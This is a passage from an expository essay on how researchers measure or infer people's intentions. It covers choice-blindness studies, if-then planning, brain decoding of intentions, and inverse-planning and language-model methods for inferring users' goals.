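### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested people's explanations more directly in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and, on some trials, explained the choice while looking at it.

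The 120 participants each did this with 15 pairs of faces. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick with hidden duplicate cards to hand over the face that the participant had rejected. The results included 354 of these swaps. Participants noticed only 13% of them at the time, and no more than 26% when the count includes swaps they claimed afterwards to have spotted.

Participants justified choices they hadn't made with about as much detail, emotion and certainty as their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. A man who said he had chosen a woman for her earrings, when the woman he had pointed to wore none, cannot have been reporting his reason. Johansson and colleagues called the failure to notice the switch *choice blindness*.

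These participants resemble Anscombe's shopper, who comes home with the wrong item and doesn't check it against the list. The experiment shows that people can give a convincing reason for a choice without remembering making it. The reasons they gave for their real choices may still have been true, since a person can invent an explanation in one case and remember one in another. The researchers couldn't tell invented reasons from remembered ones by their wording. The participants may also have had a real preference between the two strangers' faces when they pointed, but one too unimportant to remember for long.

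Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013) and added a guided interview about some of the choices. The interviewer avoided asking "why", which invites theories. Instead, the interviewer helped participants recall the moment of choosing in detail, such as where their attention went first and what they noticed next. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. The researchers concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with the right kind of effort.

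The result is good evidence that the information was not lost. It is less clear whether it shows access to the *process* of choosing. Anyone who spends several minutes recalling a face will remember it better, and a participant who remembers the face can detect a swap without knowing why they preferred it. An interviewer who leads a participant through a choice may also shape the description, and nobody had an independent record of the process to check it against. There is stronger support for the practical lesson that researchers get better answers by asking careful questions about what a person noticed than by asking a quick "why?"

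All of these experiments concern choices that people had already made. A person asked about a future intention can decide on the spot, and if she does, her answer is true. But false beliefs about their past answers can also affect what people intend to do. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked Swedish voters before a general election which coalition they meant to vote for, and surveyed them on issues that divided the two. The researchers secretly altered the answers to favour the other side and asked the voters to explain them. Voters detected no more than 22% of the alterations. When asked again about their voting intention, up to 48% were willing to consider switching sides, while ordinary polls suggested that at most 10% were.

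Being willing to consider a switch is much weaker than intending one, and the study did not establish how these people voted. Many may have gone back to their old party by the next day. The study does suggest that people who give a firm answer to the usual question, "Whom will you vote for?", can still be quite open on the issues, which that question doesn't measure.

### If-then planning

People can't intend something on command, but they can make themselves more likely to act on an intention they already have. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer recommends a plan of the form "If situation X arises, then I will do Y", which he calls an *implementation intention*. Someone who keeps putting off reading a draft might decide, "If I sit down with my coffee on Tuesday, then I will open the draft." According to Gollwitzer, the plan makes the situation easier to notice and ties the action to it, so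 she doesn't have to decide again on Tuesday.

*Combining Motivational and Volitional Interventions to Promote Exercise Participation* (Milne, Orbell and Sheeran, 2002) shows the difference between strengthening an intention and planning to carry it out. One group of students read material about exercise and heart disease, which strengthened their intentions to exercise. In the following week, 35% of them exercised, compared with 38% of a control group. Another group read the same material and wrote down when and where they would exercise, and 91% of that group exercised. These figures come from the students' own reports, and few later studies have found effects as large.

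In 2006, Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. *The When and How of Planning*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, covers 642 tests and reports effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better if they had an explicit if-then form, if people rehearsed them, and if people were already strongly motivated. Effects outside the laboratory can be modest. When Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011) mailed employees a prompt to write down the date and time they would get a flu vaccination, the share vaccinated at the firm's clinics rose from about 33% to 37%. This prompt was weaker than a full if-then plan, but the researchers could check the result against clinic records.

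Planning of this kind is an example of what Hieronymi calls managerial control. It requires the person to have a goal already, so it can't supply one. If the user doesn't yet know how blunt she wants the section on her firm's weaknesses to be, making an if-then plan won't settle the question. She could still plan to work on it: "If the draft arrives, then I will read that section aloud to a colleague before I reply."

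## Recording and stimulating the brain

Researchers can't interpret a brain recording until they know which activity goes with which intention. They learn this from trials in which they already know the intention, because they told the person what to intend, saw what she did next, or asked her. So brain recording can still have the problems of questionnaires, even though the person in the scanner doesn't have to say anything. If she misreports her intention when asked, the mistake carries over into the reading of her brain.

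### How decoding works

*Decoding* means using a trained statistical model to predict a mental state or choice from recorded brain activity. Many of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of the brain called voxels, each a few millimetres across. These changes lag several seconds behind nerve cell activity. As Haynes and Rees explain in *Decoding mental states from brain activity in humans*, conventional analyses consider each voxel separately. A decoder uses the pattern across many voxels, so it can distinguish two states even if the total activity is the same.

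In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007) applied this method to plans that eight people kept to themselves. At the word "select", each person silently chose to add or subtract, and held that choice for 2.7 to 10.8 seconds. Two numbers then appeared, followed by four possible answers: the sum, the difference and two wrong numbers. The researchers labelled each trial as addition or subtraction based on the answer the person picked. The answers appeared in random positions, so nobody could prepare a finger movement during the delay.

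Each person completed eight runs of 32 trials. For each run, the researchers estimated one typical pattern of activity for planned additions and one for planned subtractions. They trained a classifier, a program that looks for a rule separating two sets of patterns, on the labelled patterns from seven runs. The classifier then labelled the two patterns from the eighth. The test data must be new because a classifier with enough voxels can find a rule that perfectly fits random noise in the training data. The researchers repeated this until every run had served once as the test, and compared the average accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

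Accuracy was highest, at 71%, in the medial prefrontal cortex, which is on the inner surface of the front of the brain. Once people started the sum, accuracy there fell to chance, and a region further back carried the information instead.

Each test pattern summarised about 16 trials, and a single trial is much noisier, so the 71% isn't a measure of how often the researchers could tell what someone was planning on a given trial. The figure also comes from the best of many positions in the brain, so it is probably partly due to luck. The result is still good evidence that activity differed between the two plans before anyone could act on them.

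Whether a decoder's accuracy can be distinguished from chance depends on the number of tests. A fair coin gives 56 or more heads in 100 tosses about one time in seven, but it almost never gives 560 or more in 1,000. An accuracy slightly above 50% can therefore be reliable and still give a researcher very little information about one person's plan. If two options are equally likely and the decoder is equally accurate for both, 71% accuracy provides about 0.13 bits of information and 56% provides about 0.01. A truthful answer from the person would provide one bit.

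### Predicting a choice before the person reports making it

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues asked people to press a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. A stream of letters changed every half second, and participants had to remember which letter was showing when they decided which button to press. Participants reported making almost nine out of ten decisions within the last second before the press. The researchers tried the task on 36 people, scanned 14 who chose left and right about equally often without being told to, and analysed the data from 12.

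Classifiers did better than chance at predicting which hand a person would use, based on activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, or around the precuneus, towards the back. The scans contained this information seven seconds before the reported decision. Changes in blood oxygen lag behind brain activity, so Soon and colleagues estimated that the activity itself occurred up to ten seconds before the decision. They concluded that the brain had begun to prepare the decision long before the person was aware of it.

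These early predictions were not very accurate. *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes* (Lages, Boyle and Jaworska, 2013) reports 60% accuracy for a later study in which people chose between adding and subtracting, and describes the results for left and right as similar. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, a 2011 follow-up with a stronger scanner, reports at most 57%.

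Very different things in the brain could produce an accuracy of 60%. Each choice may start with a slight leaning that the person follows six times out of ten. Or a fifth of the choices may be settled early and the rest still open, in which case guessing would get half of the rest right, bringing the total to 60%. Or all the choices may be settled early, and the scanner may detect them unreliably. Only in the last case would an intention always have been present seven seconds ahead.

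Lages and colleagues suspect that the classifier was picking up patterns in the order of people's choices. People are bad at behaving randomly, and if someone switches hands on 60% of trials, a decoder that detects which button they pressed last can predict the next press with 60% accuracy. Soon and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They pointed out that the predictive information grew stronger as the previous trial receded, whereas a leftover trace of the last press should fade. They also found that the number of presses in a row with the same hand followed an exponential distribution, as it would if people chose at random. But the second argument is weak, because anyone who switches at a constant rate produces an exponential distribution, whether the rate is 50% or 60%.

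Another difficulty comes from lining up the recordings at the moment of the press. It arose first over the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of electrical activity before people move of their own accord. In the 1980s, Benjamin Libet and colleagues found that it began several hundred milliseconds before people said they had decided to move, and many readers concluded that the brain had decided first. In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the build-up may mostly reflect random fluctuations. In their model, a quantity x changes in small steps of time Δt:

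change in x = (I − kx)Δt + noise

Here I is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move at some point, and k is the rate at which x leaks away. The person moves when x crosses a threshold. Suppose I is 0.1 and k is 0.5. The push and the leak cancel out when x is 0.2, so x hovers around that value. If the threshold is 0.3, the push alone never carries x that far, and the person moves only when noise carries it the rest of the way. A researcher who lines up many recordings at the moment of movement and averages them will see a smooth climb, because every recording ends with x at the threshold, even though the model contains no decision to move before that point.

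In the original model, the noise at one moment is independent of the noise at the next. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, replaces this with noise that is correlated over time, as real neural noise is. The review *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* describes evidence that fits the general idea. People are more likely to move when the motor regions of the brain happen to be more excitable, and they also react faster to a signal then.

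Fluctuations may not be the whole explanation, however. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) compared people who chose when to skip ahead in a tedious waiting task with people who skipped on instruction. Recordings varied less from trial to trial as a skip approached, and the drop was larger when people chose the moment themselves. This suggests a consistent process of preparation. The model can reproduce this pattern only if the noise also shrinks before a movement.

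Schurger's model concerns when people move, whereas Soon and colleagues predicted which hand they would use. Rusconi and Valleriani (2016), in *Predict or classify*, found a similar problem with predicting choices. They simulated random choices between two equivalent options, using trials that contained no information about the coming choice. When they lined up the trials at the final event, a standard classifier distinguished the two outcomes long before that event. Lining up the trials requires knowing when each one will end, which nobody can know in advance. Above-chance accuracy seven seconds early is therefore not enough to establish an early decision, although the simulation doesn't prove that Soon and colleagues' result arose this way.

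### Whether an intention looks the same in another context

If the brain has a general representation of an intention, such as the intention to open a carton, a classifier that learns to recognise it at the breakfast table should also recognise it in a supermarket. Uithol, Görgen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions*. They scanned 30 people and excluded four who made too many mistakes.

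Each trial began with a photograph of a breakfast or a supermarket and a sentence describing a situation. In one situation, the participant had poured milk into a glass and put the lid back on, which suggests putting the carton down. Others suggested opening something. Participants imagined themselves in the situation and decided what to do, then looked at an empty screen for six seconds. The words or symbols for "open" and "place" then appeared on opposite sides of the screen, and participants pressed a button on the side of their choice. The sides varied at random, so a decoder could not succeed by detecting which finger a participant was preparing to move. Each action had two reasons in each context, and each participant did 160 trials.

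The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish "open" from "place" using trials with one reason and one context. They then tested it on new trials in which the reason and context stayed the same, only the reason changed, only the context changed, or both changed. When both stayed the same, accuracy was between 54.3% and 56.2% in the four parts of the brain they examined (parietal, premotor and prefrontal cortex, and the cerebellum). This was reliably above the 50% expected by chance, but low even though each test pattern summarised up to four trials.

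The classifiers still worked when only the reason changed, as one would expect if people can have the same intention for different reasons. This also makes it less likely that the classifiers had merely learned to recognise a particular sentence. When only the context changed, accuracy was between 49.8% and 51.9%, and it was not reliably above chance in any of the four regions.

A failure to decode is weaker evidence than a success, so Uithol and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the tests in which only the context changed, the data were between about 1.3 and 2.2 times as likely if the region held no usable information as if it did. These ratios only slightly favour the absence of a general pattern, so there may be one that is too faint for the method to detect. The evidence that changing the context made decoding worse is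 somewhat better, since the researchers found a significant effect of context in three of the four regions.

One result also fits the conclusion poorly. When both the reason and the context changed, accuracy in the parietal cortex was 53.2%, and the Bayes factor was about six to one in favour of information being present. If a change of context removes the information, changing the reason as well should not restore it. The 53.2% may be too high by chance, or the 51.9% for a change of context alone may be too low. A sample of 26 people is too small to settle the matter when the effects are only a few percentage points.

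Uithol and colleagues consider two explanations. An intention may have a common core across contexts that fMRI can't detect, either because the parts that vary with context mask it or because the brain combines the intention with its context in a way that a simple classifier can't separate. Or there may be no such core, and people may put together each action to suit its surroundings without first forming an abstract intention.

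Even the second explanation would not show that a person who opens a carton in both places has two different intentions. Her states in the two places could play the same role, leading to the same choices and ruling out the same alternatives, without sharing a pattern of activity, just as there are many ways to place the same order in Dennett's stockbroker example. The result is still a serious problem for measurement, because a decoder trained on a user's brain activity when she wants a board report to be formal might not recognise the same wish when she writes an email.

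Other imaging studies agree even less about where intentions are. Thinnes-Elker, Iljina and colleagues (2012), in *Intention Concepts and Brain-Machine Interfacing*, collected 22 studies of intention in healthy people, which reported 303 peaks of activity across much of the brain. Only two small clusters appeared consistently, both in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements. One likely reason is that the studies used "intention" to mean different things, from moving a finger now to remembering an errand for later. Uithol and colleagues found no information about intentions in the medial prefrontal cortex, where Haynes and colleagues had decoded them with 71% accuracy. Choosing an arithmetic operation and deciding what to do with a carton may depend on different regions, or one of the findings may not be robust.

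### Left hand or right hand

Decoders do better with movements than with abstract plans. In *Motor Intentions Decoded from fMRI Signals* (Ruiz, Lee and colleagues, 2024), ten people saw an arrow pointing left or right for 1.5 seconds, which indicated the hand they would imagine using. They waited for the next cue, then imagined reaching for a tool, grasping it and lifting it towards the shoulder. During the wait, classifiers distinguished left from right with 63.1% accuracy in the posterior parietal cortex and 61.9% in the premotor cortex. During the imagined movement, accuracy in these regions rose to between 80% and 91%. Eye movements and muscle activity gave results near the 50% chance level, so small real movements don't seem to explain the decoders' accuracy.

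The figures for the waiting period are harder to interpret. The arrow set the intention, so a classifier that detected a memory of the arrow would score just as well. Some participants may also have started imagining too early. Ruiz and colleagues reject this explanation because classifiers could easily distinguish waiting from imagining, but faint or partial imagery would also look different from full imagery. The timing is also a concern because the analysis used scans from three seconds after the arrow appeared, to allow for the lag in blood oxygen. By then, participants had already been imagining the movement for a second and a half.

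Scalp electrodes can track brain activity much faster than fMRI, but they locate it less precisely. Salvaris and Haggard (2014), in *Decoding Intention at Sensorimotor Timescales*, trained a decoder on people tapping a finger, or imagining tapping it, for several seconds at a time. They then tested it on a quick task in which an arrow showed which hand to prepare and a signal to press followed at an unpredictable moment. Decoding began to improve 200 to 400 milliseconds after the arrow appeared and reached a score of 0.83, where chance is 0.5. The score is the probability that the decoder gives a higher "right-hand" rating to a randomly chosen right-hand trial than to a randomly chosen left-hand one. Muscle recordings distinguished the hands only after the signal to press, so the decoder was detecting preparation rather than movement.

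Six participants also did a version in which they could follow the arrow or ignore it. Anyone who ignored it prepared the opposite hand, so a decoder that only detected the arrow would have failed on those trials. The actual decoder worked equally well whether people followed or ignored the arrow, which is better evidence that it was detecting their own choice than anything in the study with imagined movements.

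The score for free choices was 0.75, compared with 0.82 for instructed ones in the same six people. Salvaris and Haggard treat decoding accuracy as a measure of the strength of an intention and suggest that people intend their own choices less strongly than instructed ones. But people pressed at almost the same speed in both conditions, which one wouldn't expect if their intentions were weaker for free choices. Some people may also have been undecided for part of the delay, and a decoder trained on long, deliberate tapping may be worse at detecting free choices.

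### Implants and inner speech

Electrodes inside the skull give much clearer signals, and people with paralysis can use them to control a device. Such a brain–machine interface can work without detecting what the person wants. In the indirect systems Thinnes-Elker and colleagues describe, for example, imagining a leg movement steers a robotic arm to the right and imagining a tongue movement steers it to the left. The arm goes where the user wants because she has learned the code, as she would with a joystick. A direct system would instead detect the intention to grasp a cup and have the arm grasp it.

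In *Decoding motor imagery from the posterior parietal cortex of a tetraplegic human* (2015), Tyson Aflalo and colleagues recorded from small groups of neurons in a man paralysed in all four limbs. The researchers could decode from this activity where he imagined moving, the path of the movement and the kind of movement it was. The destination matters most here because it is closer to an aim than a muscle command is, and a machine given the destination can work out the path. But "reach for the left target" is a very simple aim, and the researchers specified the possible targets. The study also had only one participant.

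Language gives people many more options than a set of targets. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025) worked with four people whose paralysis had severely affected their speech and who had electrodes in the motor cortex. The participants imagined saying sentences, and a decoder turned the activity into text in real time. In the best case, it got about 74% of the words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. Imagined and attempted speech produced similar patterns of activity, but the researchers also found a component that distinguished them, which they called a "motor-intent" dimension.

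Kunz and colleagues also tested whether the decoder could pick up words that people did not mean to share. It detected some words people used when silently counting or memorising a sequence. To protect users, the researchers trained one version to ignore inner speech and another to start only after the user had thought of a password.

This is a great advance in communication, but it provides the user's words, not her intent. If she silently says "Write a competitive analysis for our product", a perfect decoder will produce the same incomplete request she would have typed. On Carruthers's view, even a sentence such as "I'll send it tonight" is only evidence of a decision. People also say things to themselves that they don't intend, such as a reply they rehearse but would never send.

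### Realising that one needs information

Yashar Moshfeghi and colleagues have studied an earlier stage, when someone realises she doesn't know something and needs to look it up. In *Understanding Information Need* (2016), they scanned 24 people answering questions. Activity across a network of brain regions differed between questions participants could answer and questions they would have had to search for. In a 2019 paper, the researchers used such differences to predict when a need for information arose, aiming to build search engines that help before anyone types a query.

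An assistant could use a signal of this kind to decide when to offer help, but not what help to offer. In the scanner, the experimenter had supplied the question, so everyone already knew what the missing information was about. The participants needed a fact, whereas a user with a vague sense that her draft lacks something may be unsure what she wants. The experiment doesn't show whether she would produce a similar signal.

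### What stimulation can produce

In all of these studies, researchers recorded brain activity and compared it with what people did, said or had been told to do. Stimulating the brain comes closer to intervening directly on intention than any other method, because it can change how a person feels about moving without giving her a reason to move.

In *Movement Intention after Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009), Michel Desmurget and colleagues applied small electric currents to the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. When the researchers stimulated the right inferior parietal cortex, patients reported a strong intention and desire to move the opposite hand, arm or foot. When they stimulated the left, patients reported an intention to move their lips or to talk. The patients did not move, and their muscles showed no activity. Ruiz and colleagues cite these reports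 to support the view that both the intention to move and the awareness of moving arise in parietal regions.

With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved, although their muscles were still inactive. Stimulating the premotor cortex made patients move a limb or their mouth, but they firmly denied having moved.

The current clearly caused the feelings, which is more than any recording could establish. But the standard of intervention also requires evidence that the intention causes the behaviour, and the experiment doesn't provide it, because patients who reported an intention did not act and those who moved were unaware of moving. A brief current may be a poor imitation of a normal intention, which would also involve the regions that carry out the action, but in that case the experiment can't show what a normal intention does.

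It is also doubtful that the patients had intentions in the sense of being settled on doing something. Uithol and colleagues distinguish an *urge* to make a specific movement, produced by stimulation near the supplementary motor area, from a *desire* to make some unspecified movement, produced by stimulation of the parietal cortex. Thinnes-Elker and colleagues call the parietal effect an urge as well. Whichever term is right, a person can have an urge to cough during a concert and be determined not to. Nothing suggests that these patients had considered whether to move, let alone settled the question, as Hieronymi's account requires. None of them came to want an outcome with conditions attached, such as a hand raised to catch the surgeon's attention. A sudden wish to move an arm also does not much resemble an intention to drink a toxin the following afternoon.

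The only evidence for these feelings is what the patients said. A patient who feels something strange in her arm during surgery has to find words for it, and "I wanted to move" may be the closest description. The effects were specific to each side of the brain, so it is unlikely that patients were just guessing what the researchers hoped to hear, but they may still have been interpreting what they felt.

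### From two options to an open-ended aim

Most of these decoders chose between two options that the experimenter had set, but requests involve many more. If the user's document involved only ten yes-or-no details, such as whether it should be blunt about her firm's weaknesses, there would be 1,024 possible combinations. A decoder that got each detail right 71% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right about 3% of the time. It would also need training on each detail.

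A classifier usually has to be trained afresh for each person, because the patterns it learns differ from brain to brain. Training also doesn't work for everyone. Salvaris and Haggard tested 20 people but could use only 12. They excluded five whose recordings contained too much interference from eyes and muscles, and three whose brain rhythms didn't change measurably when they moved. They accept that their results apply only to a selected group.

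A more basic obstacle is getting labelled recordings. To train a decoder to recognise that the user wants a blunt section, a researcher would need dozens of recordings from occasions when she was known to want one. People can form an intention to add numbers or press a button on demand, because they can pick an option for no particular reason and carry it out a few seconds later. But the user can't want bluntness on demand, and if the researcher asked her to imagine wanting it, the decoder would learn to recognise the imagining, which may look different in the recordings from actually wanting it.

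A classifier trained on two labels always returns one of them, so it will return "blunt" or "gentle" even if the user has not yet decided how blunt the section should be. A researcher could add a third label for people who are undecided, or have the program return no label when its scores are close. But close scores may result from a noisy recording as easily as from indecision. To distinguish the two, the researcher would need trials in which people are known to be undecided, and would have to establish that without asking a question that might lead them to decide.

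## Inferring goals from behaviour

People routinely guess each other's goals from behaviour. If a colleague picks up an empty mug and heads for the door, others can guess what she wants without asking. Psychologists have modelled such guesses as *inverse planning*. A planner works out which actions would achieve a goal, and an observer works backwards from the actions to the goal that would explain them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is compatible with any goal, so the observer has to assume something about how people plan, usually that they pursue their goals fairly efficiently.

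### Bayes' rule in a corridor

Suppose a woman is standing in a corridor, with a café five steps to the east and a printer five steps to the west. She uses the printer four times as often as the café, so an observer starts with a probability of 0.8 for the printer and 0.2 for the café. She takes one step east.

The observer first works out how likely this step would be under each goal. If she wants the café, going east gets her there in five steps, whereas starting with a step west would make it seven. If each step costs her 1 unit and she chooses according to the formula for noisy choice with β = 1, she steps east with a probability of about 0.88. If she wants the printer, the numbers are reversed and the probability is about 0.12. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the starting probabilities:

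P(goal | step) = P(step | goal) × P(goal) / P(step)

For the café, the numerator is 0.88 × 0.2 = 0.176, and for the printer it is 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.096. P(step) is their sum, 0.272. The café now has a probability of 0.176/0.272, or about 0.65, and the printer has about 0.35.

The layout of the building matters as much as the step. If a locked door blocked the corridor to the west, and the only way to the printer led past the café, she would step east for either goal. Seeing that step would leave the observer's probabilities at 0.2 and 0.8.

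*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people reason in this way. In three experiments, participants watched animations of a figure moving through a simple maze and judged its goals or predicted its next movements. The researchers compared several models of the observer. In one, the figure keeps a single goal throughout. In another, it can change its goal along the way, and in a third it can have subgoals, such as passing through a certain place first. Models that allowed for changes or subgoals matched people's judgments closely, and better than the model with one fixed goal. Which of them did best depended on the task.

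Changes of goal are particularly hard to identify in hindsight. If a figure heads for one object and then turns towards another, it may have changed its goal, or it may have wanted the second object all along and taken a poor route. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe therefore ran separate experiments on judging a goal during the movement and afterwards.

The model's close fit to participants' judgments is evidence about how observers infer goals. The figure was an animation with no goal of its own, so those judgments could not be checked for accuracy. A model that matches people's judgments would also reproduce any mistakes they make about real people, like those of Nisbett and Wilson's observers. To test whether inverse planning correctly identifies what an actor had in mind, researchers need a separate record of the actor's goal.

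### When nobody supplies the list of goals

The observer in the corridor considered only two goals. If the woman is going to see a colleague whose desk is next to the café, the probabilities for the café and the printer will still add up to 1, and each step she takes east will make the observer more confident of the wrong answer.

One remedy is to reserve some probability for "something else". Suppose the observer gives this a starting probability of 0.2, divides the rest in the same ratio as before (0.16 for the café and 0.64 for the printer), and assumes that a person with some other goal is equally likely to go either way. After one step east, the café has a probability of 0.44, the printer 0.24 and "something else" 0.32. The observer now has good reason to be cautious but still can't tell what the other goal might be.

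Older software avoided this difficulty because its designers decided in advance which goals it could recognise. Ram and colleagues give the example of dialogue systems that matched a speaker's words to a library of plans. People can ask current assistants for outcomes that no designer anticipated, so there is often no list of goals to match their requests against.

An observer can instead use what she sees to list possible goals, then judge how likely each one is. An empty mug suggests that someone is going for coffee, and a folder under the arm suggests a meeting. If she never thinks of a goal, she cannot assign it any probability, however well it would explain the evidence. Language models can produce plausible goals for almost any situation, but how well they choose between them is an open question.

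### Goals hidden in a plan

A plan contains more evidence about a goal than a single step does. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay her rent. She expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from her current account, and she has to pay overdraft fees. If the chatbot had known which steps she expected, it might have worked out the conditions she left unsaid.

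Sikes and Sreedharan built this situation into 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five standard domains, including stacking blocks and operating planetary rovers. In each problem, a simulated person wants a robot to achieve two to six goals but has told it only some of them. The person also has false beliefs about the starting situation, so the plan they expect the robot to follow won't work. A language model receives the real starting situation, the one the person believes in, the goals the robot knows about and the expected plan. It must list all the person's goals, and its answer counts as fully correct only if it includes every goal and nothing else.

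Goals are hard to infer from a plan because the plan also has side effects. Suppose the expected plan ends with block 3 on top of block 4 and block 2 in the robot's grip. The person may have wanted both, or may have wanted only the stack and expected the robot to move block 2 out of the way, and the final state is the same in either case.

In a second test, the models wrote questions about the person's goals. Another language model, DeepSeek, had the list of true goals and answered in the person's place. The models then tried again with these answers. The table shows the share of fully correct lists before and after the answers for the two models that completed most of the problems. The instructions were the same both times.

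| Domain | Gemma, before questions | Gemma, after | Qwen, before questions | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Questions helped Gemma a great deal with the blocks and made little difference elsewhere, while Qwen did worse with them in four of the five domains. But with slightly reworded instructions, Gemma improved in all five domains and Qwen in three. The percentages also exclude the many problems that the models failed to finish. Gemma, for example, completed only 63 of the 100 Rovers problems in the first test.

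A model could do worse after someone who knew the person's goals had answered its questions. One reason is that the answers led the models to add goals the person didn't have. Qwen did this in about 11% of its lists before the questions and in more than a third afterwards. DeepSeek's answers were also uneven. Some listed the goals, which left the other model little to infer, and others wrongly claimed that there were no goals beyond those the robot already knew.

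No human took part, and a problem generator produced the goals. DeepSeek had a complete list of goals, which it sometimes described badly. A real customer might not have a complete list, even if she could describe her wishes clearly. The experiment shows that these two mid-sized models are poor at separating aims from side effects and that answers to questions don't reliably fix this, but it is weaker evidence about how well they would understand a person.

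### A running description of the user

Everyday computer use doesn't come with a list of every fact that could be a goal, as a planning problem does, so *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write guesses as plain sentences. The program takes in screenshots, notifications or emails and builds a collection of statements about the user, each with a confidence rating from 1 to 10.

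The program first *proposes* a statement about the user, after writing down how the observation supports it. If the screen alternates between a draft paper and a cookery video, it might propose that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6. It then *retrieves* earlier statements on the same subject and *revises* them in light of the new evidence. If the user also sends a recipe to a colleague during a meeting, the revised statement might be that ice cream recipes regularly distract her, with a confidence of 10. Each statement also has a rate of decay, so "is eating ice cream" loses influence much sooner than "is a PhD student".

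Shaikh and colleagues compare this to Bayesian updating, but the two are only loosely similar. The observer in the corridor calculated how likely a step was under each goal. The language model generates a number without this calculation, so only a comparison with the facts can show whether the number is reliable.

For that comparison, 18 people let the program read their last 200 emails. Each then marked ten of its statements as accurate or inaccurate, along with 20 from two simplified versions of the program. They marked 76% of the full version's statements as accurate, compared with 73% and 74% for the simplified versions, so retrieval and revision barely improved accuracy.

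The researchers also checked *calibration*, which means that statements with a confidence of 0.7, for example, should be accurate about 70% of the time. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in statement i, rescaled from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 if the person marked the statement as accurate and 0 if not. A confidence of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the sum for an accurate statement and 0.64 for an inaccurate one, so lower scores are better. The full program scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version that could revise statements but not search for older ones.

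Shaikh and colleagues are generous in calling the program well calibrated. If it had given every statement a confidence of 0.76, it would have scored 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18, without distinguishing good guesses from bad ones. Its ratings were still somewhat informative, since participants marked all the statements with the highest confidence as accurate. Most of the error came from underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence in an assistant that might act on its guesses.

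In a second study, five people ran the program on their own computers for five days, along with an assistant that used it to make suggestions. They marked 79% of the sampled statements as accurate. The program's Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every statement a probability of 0.5. Participants still rated a quarter of the assistant's suggestions as strong or excellent. All five knew the researchers or knew someone who did.

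People asked to judge statements about themselves may accept ones that would fit almost anyone. For example, the statements participants marked as accurate included one that the person values their privacy. A stricter test would mix in statements written about somebody else and measure how many of them participants accept. Participants also can't confirm a motive they don't know they have, so the accuracy figures are most convincing for plain facts, such as where someone works, which may be useful to an assistant but are not intents.

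The program can easily mistake something on the screen for something the user wants. When one participant received a phishing email from a stranger, the program inferred with fairly high confidence that the participant was interested in the email's subject.

### The next action and the aim behind it

Researchers can also predict what a person will do next without inferring their goal. These predictions are easier to check than inferred goals, because researchers can observe what the person does.

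*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) used four weeks of screenshots from the phones of 20 people, covering 1,837 hours of use. A language model that can read images turned the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. The researchers trained a separate predictor for each person on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth. The predictor reads the last 16 actions, searches its notes on the person's past behaviour and predicts the next eight actions, or about two minutes of phone use.

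Another language model rated each prediction from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched what the person did. The average was 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative, a commercial model that received examples of the person's past behaviour. A rating of 0.5 or more roughly means that the prediction got the main actions right but missed some details. Of all predictions, 17.1% reached 0.5, as did 26% of those in which the predictor was most confident. The same rating model also guided the training, so the predictors may partly have learned to produce what it rates highly. However, two of the researchers compared predictions themselves and also preferred those of the trained predictors.

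These results are better than they sound, because predicting eight actions in a row is hard and people have thousands of options. But even a perfect predictor could fail to identify what the person wants. Shaikh and colleagues illustrate the prediction task with a user who snoozes her alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02. A good predictor would forecast another snooze, probably correctly. But if she set the alarm the night before because she has a train to catch, an assistant that acted on that correct forecast would silence the alarm and make her miss her train.

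The recorded snoozes aren't enough to determine what she wants. She may still mean to catch the train but be too sleepy to act on it, or she may have decided at 7:00 to take a later one. She presses the same button either way, so the prediction is equally accurate. Someone who had seen her buy the ticket could tell that she had planned to get up, and someone who saw her check the timetable at 7:01 would have evidence that the plan had changed.

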